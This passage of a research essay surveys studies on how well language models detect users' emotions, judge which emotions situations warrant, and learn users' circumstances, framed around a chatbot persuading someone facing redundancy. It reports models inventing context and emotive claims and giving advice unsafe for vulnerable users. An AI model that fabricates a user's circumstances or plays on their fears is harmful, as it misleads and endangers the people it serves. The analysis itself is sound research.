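This is a good result for GPT-4o if the aim is a plausible description, but the experts were judging which word suited the text, and only the author knew what the author felt. If the same experts read the redundancy message and had to choose between "anxious" and "relieved", most would probably choose "anxious", since the user is 52 and has until Friday to decide. That would be sensible, but Owen, who sent exactly this message, is relieved.

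The model's word could differ from the author's and still be true, since people can feel several things at once and often use emotion words loosely. Someone who writes "afraid" may also be overwhelmed. But this doesn't make plausibility a better guide to what a person feels. A chatbot that tells users what they feel will often sound right even when it is wrong, and a third party reading the conversation would have trouble noticing the mistake.

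### Rating a feeling instead of naming it

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students, who either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models estimated the narrators' emotions at least as precisely as the students did, even when the researchers analysed positive and negative emotions separately.

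The preprint of *Reading Between the Lines* credited the models with "empathic accuracy", the usual term for how closely an observer's estimate matches what the person reports. The published article instead refers to their accuracy in "emotional-appraisal", which here means estimating someone's emotion rather than evaluating an event. The new term is more cautious, because empathic accuracy in people is often linked to caring about the other person, and the test does not show that the models care about anyone.

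The two studies can both be right, partly because they made different comparisons. Oded and colleagues compared models with students, while Shu and colleagues compared them with the people who wrote the texts. A model can outperform a student and still fall well short of the narrator's own account.

The tasks also differ. Studies of empathic accuracy usually use rating scales, so near misses get some credit. If an author writes "disheartened" and a model answers "frustrated", the model fails the exact-word test. If both had rated the feeling from very unpleasant to very pleasant, they might have given the same number.

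Many studies also score ratings by correlation, which measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose four users rate their moods as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model estimates 0, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model has underestimated every mood. A high correlation shows that a model can put feelings in order, but a persuader needs the actual level to know whether a user's fear is already excessive.

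Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure for a newer model, GPT-5, in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*. They were competing in a contest that used texts by American service workers, who answered "How are you feeling?" and then rated their own feelings. The workers rated valence (how pleasant the feeling was) from 0 to 4 and arousal (how activated or agitated they felt) from 0 to 2.

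GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.667 with the writers' own ratings of valence and at 0.554 with their ratings of arousal. Its average error was about 0.6 of a point for valence and 0.35 for arousal. It ranked first overall among 25 teams, and these results suggest that a current model can often tell whether someone describing their feelings is in a good or bad state.

In early trials, the models leaned towards extreme ratings, so the researchers told them to choose the weakest rating that the text supported. In EXPRESS, models instead tended to understate strong feelings. A designer therefore cannot correct models by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

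Even perfect ratings of valence and arousal may not distinguish fear from anger, since both are unpleasant and agitating. But an angry user and a frightened one need different replies. If Marta is angry with her manager, she may turn the offer down out of spite, whereas if she is frightened, she may accept it in a panic. To tell these states apart, a chatbot has to name the emotion, which the models in EXPRESS did poorly.

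### Getting to know the user

Hryhoryeva and colleagues found that giving an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, examples of a user's earlier texts and ratings made little difference to how well it judged that user's feelings, at least over a few weeks of short entries. Such examples might be expected to help, because "fine" can mean content from one user and miserable from another. With 15 of the user's own examples in the prompt, the correlation for valence was 0.647. With 15 examples from other people it was 0.629, and another version of the prompt without the user's history reached 0.657.

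The researchers also tried to predict how each person's feelings would change by the next entry, which is closer to what a persuader wants to know. Their best system used no text, only the person's recent ratings and a few numbers summarising that person's patterns. A very simple method that used only the last rating did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.615 for valence and 0.670 for arousal. When the contest's organisers added text to that method, the correlations fell to 0.430 and 0.405.

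The last rating predicts a lot, probably in part because someone who has just given the highest possible rating can only stay there or go down. But few chatbot users rate their mood every day, so a chatbot would usually lack the information that predicted best.

### Feelings that nobody mentions

The writers in these studies had mostly set out to describe how they felt. The Reddit posters had named an emotion, and the service workers were answering a question about their feelings. Nearly half of the workers' entries were just lists of feeling words. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on whether to accept voluntary redundancy may not mention a feeling.

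*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models. As its title indicates, a model can capture the label that people give to an emotion without capturing how uncertain they are about it. This could matter when a message names no feeling, because readers are likely to disagree about what its author feels, while a chatbot might identify only one emotion.

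### Voice and face

Some chatbots can now hear a user's voice or see their face, which might reveal feelings the user does not put into words, but faces are a poor guide to emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed studies of adults in many cultures, infants and children, and people blind from birth. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than they would by chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

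Reading a user's emotion from their face is difficult because people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make that face for other reasons. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, which found that people made the expected face in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average.

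A rough calculation suggests that a chatbot could infer little about anger from a scowl. Suppose one user in ten is angry, angry users scowl 22 per cent of the time, and other users scowl 5 per cent of the time because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Only the 22 per cent comes from the research; the other figures are assumptions. Of 1,000 users, 22 would be angry and scowling, and 45 would be scowling without being angry. About two out of three scowls would be false alarms, and 78 of the 100 angry users would not be scowling.

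According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, professional actors portrayed the same emotion with different facial expressions, and similar expressions did not reliably go with the same emotion.

Some tests of AI models nevertheless report high scores. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises a test of three models, all since replaced by newer ones, on a standard set of photographs. GPT-4o identified 86 per cent of the expressions, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74 per cent. The models were weak at recognising fear, which they mistook for surprise in 36 to 52 per cent of cases. The people in the photographs posed their expressions on request, so the correct answer was the expression they had tried to make, whatever they felt at the time.

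Better software would not remove this limitation. According to the Association for Psychological Science press release *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), programs may detect facial movements, but "they do not detect the psychological meaning" of them.

Voice may add information to the words, but it can also conflict with them. Results from models that analyze a speaker's words and models that analyze the sound of the voice tend to agree about valence, but much less about arousal. A chatbot that used both would often have to choose which to rely on when judging how agitated the user was. It is also unclear whether a chatbot gains much from hearing or seeing the user. In the Hebrew University study, some of the students could see and hear the narrators, but the models did at least as well with only the transcripts.

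If Marta discussed the offer on a video call, a chatbot might see her frown as she read the terms. She could be frightened or working out how many months of rent the payment would cover.

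## Do language models and people agree on which emotion a situation warrants?

A chatbot that cannot tell what a user feels might still judge which emotion the user's situation warrants. Anyone who knew that Marta has two children and two months' savings could see that she has reason to be afraid, without knowing how afraid she is. Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people describe events and react to them, so they may have absorbed common opinion about which emotions suit which events. If common opinion is usually right, a persuading AI could rely on it.

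### Ways of measuring agreement

Suppose 100 people read the full facts of a redundancy offer and rate how much fear it warrants from 0 to 10. Half of them answer 2 and the other half answer 8. Researchers could compare a model's answers with:

- a key, which is an answer that experts or a theory fix in advance. If the experts settle on 8, a model that answers 8 is right and half the people are wrong.
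- the average, which here is 5, although nobody gave that answer.
- the whole distribution. Researchers put the question to the model many times and check whether its answers split as people's did. A model that answers 5 every time matches the average perfectly but fails this test.

An answer key is the most direct evidence of which emotion is warranted, if the people who wrote it had good grounds for their answers and were asking which emotion fits. Averages and distributions of people's answers only record opinion, but a distribution also shows whether people agree. A persuader should be slower to alarm someone if half of well-informed people would call the fear excessive.

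Most studies, however, ask what someone would feel in a situation, not what they ought to feel.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies, many of whom were university students.

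In one test item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The right answer is presumably relief, because the answer key follows appraisal theory, which links relief to the end of something unwelcome.

| Test | Task | Basis of the key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | choose what someone most likely feels, or what caused a feeling | appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
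| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | choose the two emotions someone felt | signs that theory and research link to each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: regulation | choose two thoughts you would have | a list of helpful and unhelpful ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
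| Geneva Emotional Competence Test: management | choose how you would respond to someone else's emotion | a theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the understanding and knowledge tests are about which emotion someone feels. In simple items, this is much the same as which emotion fits. For example, Alfonso is rid of something bad, so relief is both likely and fitting.

The regulation test shows that an answer key can fail to match the emotion a situation warrants. In a sample item, you finish an important project and your boss complains that you neglected the others. The scoring rewards thoughts that help people cope, such as recalling a client's praise, and penalises self-blame, which apparently includes thinking you should have been better organised. But if you did neglect the other projects, some self-reproach is warranted. A model with a perfect score on this test might talk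 users out of emotions their situations warrant.

The models' training data may also have included some of the questions. The full item lists for three of the tests are public, and Schlegel and colleagues report no check for this. But memorization probably does not explain all of the results, because the models scored highest on the regulation test, whose items are under copyright and do not appear in full in the article. That score may instead be high because the test's unhelpful thoughts are easy to spot.

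ChatGPT-4 also wrote 105 new scenarios and supplied the answers. Judges found that 88 per cent of the scenarios were not especially similar to any original, and people scored about the same on the new tests as on the old ones (63 and 62 per cent). But there were large differences on individual tests. On the Geneva knowledge test, people agreed with the original key 68 per cent of the time and with ChatGPT-4's key only 47 per cent. The new items may have been harder, or ChatGPT-4 may have got some answers wrong.

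### Average ratings of words and pictures

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. One task was to rate the word "respectful" for happiness from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each model 20 times and compared its average ratings with people's.

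GPT-4o's ratings were generally the closest to people's. For words, their correlations with people's ratings were 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, sadness, anger, fear and disgust, 0.90 for valence, and 0.79 for arousal. Across all the models and sets of material, agreement was weakest for arousal, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.81.

These results show that models can identify the usual emotional associations of words and images. This is not enough to judge which emotion a situation warrants, because a word on its own gives no information about a person's circumstances. Owen might agree that "redundancy" is a sad word and still be delighted with his offer.

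The models' ratings also varied less from run to run than people's ratings varied from person to person. This is partly expected, because the 20 "participants" were a single model answering repeatedly. But other studies have also found this lower variation.

### The variety within one emotion

*Too Categorical to be Human* examines this narrowness in eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers assembled 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. They asked 72 people in the United States to imagine being in a scenario and feeling a named emotion, such as guilt. Participants then rated the situation on 17 appraisals, including how pleasant it was and how much effort it took. The models received the same instructions.

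The 17 ratings place each scenario at a point in a 17-dimensional space, and the scenarios for one emotion form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how far apart the clouds for different emotions were, and how far apart two random halves of the same cloud were. They then calculated:

separation ratio = distance between emotions ÷ distance within an emotion

Every model had a higher ratio than the human participants. The models' clouds were tighter and further apart, and the two models named above had some of the tightest. A simple classifier for predicting the emotion from the appraisals scored 0.26 on people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 on the models', where 1 is perfect.

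Some of the messiness in the human data is noise, since each scenario had fewer than four raters on average, but the researchers report that their findings hold when they allow for this. They also found that each participant appraised scenarios in a fairly consistent way. When they randomly split each person's scenarios into two halves, individual differences in one half correlated at 0.66 with those in the other. This suggests that when people disagree about an event, it is often because they have stable differences in outlook rather than because they answered carelessly.

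A persuading AI with one standard picture of each emotion could misjudge a user even after naming the emotion correctly. Suppose two users both fear losing their jobs, one because they might miss the rent and the other because they would have nothing to do all day. The AI may talk to both of them about money.

The researchers also repeated the experiment without telling the models which emotion each scenario was about. On average, the models settled on a different emotion from the intended one 47 per cent of the time, although human checkers had confirmed that the scenarios clearly evoked the intended emotions. This figure is hard to interpret because another model sorted the answers into categories and the human participants did not attempt the task. Still, it suggests that the 81 per cent score on multiple-choice tests may overstate how well models do without a short list of answers to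 choose from.

Models also rated the same bad events as less unpleasant and less effortful when they appraised the scenarios as happening to someone else. A chatbot advising a user is always judging someone else's situation, so it might underestimate how bad being made redundant would be for them.

Models that produce uniform answers are also poorly placed to notice when people would disagree, as the open models in CAREBench failed to do.

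### Is the emotion appropriate?

Few studies seem to have asked both people and models whether an emotion is appropriate, excessive or misplaced. The closest equivalent is a study of behaviour, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 actions with 15 settings into 555 cases, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate some of these were from 0 to 9, and then asked models to predict the average rating for each case.

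GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the group average by a mean of 0.68 of a point, which was closer than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96 per cent of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. A participant who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus counts as inaccurate even if she knows that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who judge appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard.

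The models also made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro underestimated people's rating too.

Even a perfect score would not show that language models and people agree on which emotion a situation warrants, because an emotion can be warranted even when expressing it is inappropriate. For example, crying at a job interview may be inappropriate, but if the applicant has just heard that her father has died, her grief fits her situation.

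A user's tone might also distort a model's judgement. According to *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding emotional context to a case changed seven models' ratings of how morally acceptable it was. In one set of cases, this reversed the ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims up to 20 per cent of the time. People showed no such systematic shifts. If emotional context also affects judgements about whether an emotion fits a situation, a chatbot might assess the same redundancy offer differently depending on how upset the user sounds.

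### Differences between cultures

The people compared with models so far have mostly been from a few Western countries. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Emirates the same 400 questions. Each question described an event and asked how the reader would feel. At least five people in each country chose from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and no particular emotion, and the majority answer became that country's label for that question.

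Any two countries had the same label for only 29 to 55 per cent of the events. Not tipping a waiter, for example, produced guilt in the United States and Mexico but no particular emotion in Germany or the Emirates. GPT-4 answered "guilt" to the tipping example for all six countries, even when the researchers told it which country it lived in. Its accuracy with English prompts ranged from 40 per cent for India to 64 per cent for Mexico.

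The labels also have problems. For Germany, 87 per cent of them were "no particular emotion", so a program that always gave this answer would have beaten GPT-4's 51 per cent. This was the label even for having your parents arrange your marriage without consulting you. Most Germans would probably feel something about that, but the respondents may have been reluctant to claim an emotion about something that had not happened to them. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting discards minority views. If three of five people answer "anger" and two answer "sadness", the label is "anger".

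*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, built from scenarios selected because they were likely to evoke different emotions in different cultures. White lanterns, for example, tend to suggest mourning in East Asia but may look tranquil or festive elsewhere. Native speakers of seven languages chose from 14 emotions. The best of 17 models on the text-only scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 47 per cent, far better than guessing. Because of how the scenarios were selected, the score does not measure how models handle ordinary events.

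Prompting a model in the user's own language does not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak that language. Dai and colleagues found that the open model Gemma 3 27B matched Japanese speakers' answers on scenarios with pictures 30 per cent of the time when prompted in Japanese and 44 per cent when prompted in English.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. The European Americans expressed emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that bind people together, such as friendliness and guilt. The Latin Americans did the opposite. All six models gave the binding emotions higher ratings for both groups, so they were wrong about European Americans,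 who are well represented in their training data.

The study also measured how widely the answers were spread, using an effective number of answers:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i on the scale. N is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, and 2 for the 100 people who split evenly between 2 and 8. On the study's six-point scale, N averaged 4.94 for people in the United States and 2.79 for models answering as Americans. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, did not consistently bring them closer to people.

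These differences do not show that one culture is right and another wrong, because the same sentence can describe different situations in different countries. Guilt may fit where waiters expect tips, since failing to leave one lets someone down, but there is nothing to feel guilty about where they don't. GPT-4's uniform answer did not reflect this. Cultures may also differ over how much of an emotion to show, which has no direct bearing on fit. If a European American and a Mexican are both insulted, anger may fit equally well for both, even if only one would express it.

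### From agreement to fit

The case for trusting a model that agrees with people can be put as an argument:

1. Models usually agree with most people about which emotion a situation warrants.
2. Most people are usually right about this.
3. So models are usually right about it too.

The evidence for the first premise, that models usually agree with most people, is good for simple, familiar events but much weaker where cultures differ. The conclusion that models are usually right is also less secure than either premise. If models agree with most people in 80 per cent of cases and most people are right in 80 per cent, the models could be right in only 60 per cent. That would happen if they shared all of people's mistakes and disagreed only when people were right.

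The second premise fails when most people are wrong. If surveyed in 1851, most American men would probably have said that indignation at women's exclusion from voting was misplaced. If Sojourner Truth's argument was sound, that indignation was fitting, and a model that had learned from those men would have made the same mistake.

Sometimes there is no single right answer for the majority to find. If Pál-Wallin is right that fit depends on a person's own concerns, half the raters of a redundancy offer could say 2 and half could say 8 because each rater is imagining their own life. Both answers could be right for the people who gave them, and the average of 5 might not be right for any of them.

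One could reasonably reply that human consensus is the best evidence people have about whether an emotion fits a situation, since no instrument can measure it. People who doubt their own reactions ask their friends, and philosophers test their theories of fit against cases on which most readers agree. The answer keys to emotional-intelligence tests also rest on the judgement of experts or on theories that psychologists developed by studying people. If human advisers may rely on consensus, it seems unfair to object when a model does.

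Pooling opinions can also make them more reliable. If five people judge independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 32 per cent of the time, so pooling makes a shared prejudice worse. Consulting five models is not much like consulting five people, because in *Too Categorical to be Human*, models from different companies resembled one another more closely than groups of people did.

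The reply is strongest for emotions such as embarrassment and offence, because whether a remark is insulting depends partly on what people in that community take it to mean. It is weaker for fear. Whether Marta's job is at risk depends on her employer's finances, not on whether most strangers think it is. In such cases there is better evidence than consensus, although a chatbot may not have it.

Consensus is therefore fairly good evidence about general cases. If nearly everyone agrees that fear is warranted when a parent with two months' savings may lose her only income, a model that has learned this has probably learned something true. But it has learned only that fear fits if someone is in that position. Test vignettes supply the relevant facts about a person's situation. Alfonso's item includes the detail that the supervisor was unpleasant to work for, and without it the answer might have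 been sadness. Schlegel and colleagues themselves note that emotional situations in real conversation are often ambiguous or incomplete.

A user who writes "My supervisor is leaving" may leave out the one fact that decides between relief and sadness.

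## How much of a user's circumstances and stakes does a chat reveal?

A fact missing from one message may still reach a chatbot by another route. When the model writes a reply, it can draw on:

- the user's latest message, with any attached files;
- the earlier turns of the conversation;
- memory, meaning notes that the system saved from previous conversations;
- the operator's instructions, which come from the company that built the product.

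Marta, for example, may have mentioned her children ten messages earlier. A pension provider could give its chatbot the value of the customer's pension. An employer could run a chatbot for staff considering redundancy and instruct it to explain the terms without discussing anyone's finances.

Whether a fear fits a user's situation often depends on their savings, debts and health, and on who relies on their income. A chatbot usually gets this information only if someone types it in or connects the relevant records. It also gets only one side of any dispute. If a user writes that his manager is forcing him out, the chatbot doesn't have the account of the manager, who might say she has been trying to save his job.

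A chatbot seldom learns what happened afterwards either. Unless Marta comes back and says whether she lost her job in the spring, the developer cannot use her case to check the chatbot's estimate of the risk.

### What memory adds

Memory could fill some of these gaps. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular ChatGPT users who donated data they had requested from OpenAI. ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the entries without any request that the researchers could detect.

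Some of these entries would help a persuader judge whether an emotion fits the user's situation. They included information about economic identity for 62 per cent of participants, though not necessarily about savings. They included health information for 35 per cent, although OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store it unless the user asks. About half of the entries (52 per cent) contained psychological information, which covers desires, intentions and beliefs as well as emotions. Memory can therefore hold evidence about a user's stakes as well as their circumstances. These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time in a check on the legal categories.

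Dash and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. But an accurate entry can be out of date or about the wrong thing. One of their examples is that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". This entry would show a chatbot answering the redundancy message that the user tends to fear such decisions, but not whether this one is dangerous. Fifteen of the 80 participants had no entries.

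### How much one fact can change the estimate

Some facts are worth much more than others. Bayes's rule, which the game-show program used to infer players' motives, also shows how much a single statement should change a chatbot's estimate. It is simplest when written in odds, which here means the number of people for whom a fear fits divided by the number for whom it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

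A statement's likelihood ratio is the share of people who make it among those for whom the fear fits, divided by the share who make it among everyone else. If the ratio is 1, the statement doesn't help the AI judge whether the fear fits.

In an invented example, 10,000 people of all ages ask a chatbot about voluntary redundancy, and fear of staying in their jobs fits the situation of 4,000 of them. Of those 4,000, 3 per cent say "I'm 52", compared with 2 per cent of the other 6,000. The statement is therefore 1.5 times as common among people whose situation the fear fits, perhaps because people in their fifties have more trouble finding new jobs. The chatbot then asks all the 52-year-olds about their savings. Of those whose situation the fear fits, 30 per cent say "I have two months of savings", compared with 5 per cent of the rest, so this answer is six times as common among them.

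| | Fear of staying fits | It does not fit | Chance that it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% |
| Says "I'm 52" | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Also says "I have two months of savings" | 36 | 6 | 86% |

In odds, 4,000/6,000 × 1.5 = 1, and 1 × 6 = 6. Odds of 6 to 1 are an 86 per cent chance.

The user's age, given in the original message, raises the estimate by only 10 percentage points, while the answer about savings raises it by another 36. Without the age, the answer about savings would still have raised the estimate from 40 to 80 per cent. Marta and Owen are both 52, but their answers about savings distinguish them. If Owen's answer of six years has a ratio of one-sixth, it lowers the estimate for him from 50 to 14 per cent.

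The result also depends on the starting figure, which a chatbot would have to guess. If fear of staying fitted only 10 per cent of the people who asked, the same two statements would raise the estimate to 50 per cent instead of 86. If Marta adds that she rents her flat, the chatbot should not multiply again as if this were fully separate evidence, because people with little in savings are more likely to rent anyway.

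In the toy program, leaving was more dangerous for Marta than staying, so even an estimate of 86 per cent would not justify frightening her about staying.

### Advice for an average user

Without the answer about savings, the chatbot estimates 50 per cent for every 52-year-old. It might then give all of them the same moderate warning, which would alarm Owen for no reason and could leave Marta too calm.

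Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested the advice models give without knowing who is asking. They used Reddit posts to produce 48 questions about health and money, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions, which contained no personal details.

The researchers also recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, savings, health, family and education. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, based on how likely and how severe any harm was and whether the reply contained adequate safeguards. It rated the replies once for a generic user and again using a client's profile.

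| | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health: GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health: Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The same replies were rated about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") instead of about 5 ("safe") for highly vulnerable users, and slightly higher than before for users with low vulnerability. Judging advice by its effect on an average user therefore misses most of the danger to highly vulnerable users.

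Aisha, an invented 17-year-old client, had recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked the model how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. It told her to eat less than she burned and to weigh herself once or twice a week, advice that could trigger a relapse. It advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end of its answer. Nothing in her question distinguished her from anyone else who wanted to lose weight.

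Another client, James, supports two children on $18,000 a year from irregular work. He has no savings and owes $3,500 on credit cards, and he asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggested putting all of it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues point out that he would earn about 4 per cent on it while paying more than 20 per cent on his debt. This example is less clear than Aisha's, because the model next suggested paying off any high-interest debt. At the end of the reply, after giving its advice, the model also invited him to share details such as his debts and upcoming expenses.

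The study was exploratory, and its exact figures may be unreliable. The researchers did not check o3's ratings against human experts' ratings, and they used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability in each theme. The instructions that came with the profiles also allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, which may have produced part of the two-point drop.

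The ratings measured safety, which is different from emotional fit. But many of the facts that made advice unsafe also determine whether a fear fits the user's situation. Alarm at the idea of a diet would fit Aisha's, though a calm list of tips might suit most other people who asked her question.

### What happens when users say more

Real users often include some details about themselves. To imitate this, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to each question and collected new replies. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice, and the other used those that 100 regular users of language models said they would be most likely to disclose.

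The extra facts helped highly vulnerable users most, raising their ratings from about 3 to almost 4. But a gap of about a point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile. In finance, five facts chosen by professionals reduced the gap from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. In health, the gap was still at least 1.3 points. The researchers describe the effect of disclosure as minimal, but cutting the gap in finance by about half or more seems substantial.

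It made no significant difference whether professionals or users had chosen the facts, probably because their lists were so similar. On average, they agreed on 4.5 of the top five facts in health and 3.75 in finance. However, professionals put family situation in the top five for all four financial themes, but users did so only for savings. People like Marta who ask about money might therefore mention their income and debts but leave out their children.

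What people say they would disclose may also differ from what they type in a chat. A survey that lists savings as an option reminds people of them, but someone hurrying to meet a deadline may write only a few sentences and not mention savings.

The 14 factors also leave out what the person wants, so even a full profile would not show that Owen longs to retire.

### Guessing what the user left out

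A model that lacks context may invent it. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) found examples in *HelpBench*, which tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, based on Reddit posts. Each question had its own scoring guide. The models averaged 82 per cent, but 14 per cent of replies scored below 65 per cent.

The researchers selected posts with enough context to answer in a single reply, so the scores do not measure the effect of missing context. Some of the worst replies still came from failing to consider the situation behind the question. For example, when a user asked about removing spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that an abusive partner might become violent after finding it gone.

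Other replies went beyond what the user had said. When asked why someone had blocked the user on social media, some models speculated about that person's motives without evidence. One model called a divorce "contentious" based only on a question about security. Most models answered a neutral question about a hypothetical case of harassment with emotive language, ranging from "frustrating" to "absolutely horrifying and traumatic".

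These replies could evoke anger or fear based on facts the model had made up. Similarly, a chatbot might tell someone with a redundancy offer that their employer is obviously trying to get rid of them. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest studying when a conversation that probes for critical context would serve users better than a single complete reply.

### How often chatbots ask

A chatbot can ask for missing facts, but older models rarely did. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has several answers because there are several film versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous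 ones.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A redundancy message also differs from an ambiguous question, because "What should I do?" is clear but the right answer depends on facts about the user. Still, when Su and Cardie supplied relevant passages from Wikipedia, the models asked even less often. A chatbot with plenty of general information about redundancy might likewise overlook how little it has been told about the user.

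*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 questions that each lacked crucial information. Models scored well if they asked for that information and lost points if they asked about something less important. The average score was 24 per cent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 per cent. But GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the newest, scored between 62 and 81 per cent. Their developers have since released newer models, so the older models' scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

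Whether a model asks questions can also depend on its prompt. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 per cent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the prompt, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. The other models were not this sensitive, but Claude's result suggests that an operator could unintentionally stop a chatbot from asking questions.

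### Whether asking helps

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which often find that clarifying questions improve a model's answers or lead users to prefer them. But poor questions can make it harder for people to find information. In the redundancy example, asking about savings would be much more useful than asking for the user's exact date of birth.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how people treat an answer after responding to questions. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or arranging to have a smart lock installed. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's reply, and the other half saw a reply straight away. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, a reply might respect someone's wish to install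 the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they checked less and accepted more faulty replies. Some of their greater willingness to accept replies was reasonable, because the replies they received followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's replies matched people's preferences only by chance. But a better match to preferences does not justify overlooking a broken requirement.

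People who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of replies unchanged when the mistake concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often in the first case (23 per cent against 37 per cent).

The mistakes in this experiment were practical ones, and nobody has shown that the same happens with emotional appeals. Asking Marta about her savings would help the chatbot tell whether fear fits her situation. But if the same does happen with emotional appeals, asking might also make her less likely to notice if the chatbot then exaggerated how quickly her money would run out.

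## What can a model infer about who the user is, and how risky is it to infer vulnerability?

A chatbot can also guess personal facts or traits that a user has not stated. Researchers call this attribute inference.

### From a detail to a guess

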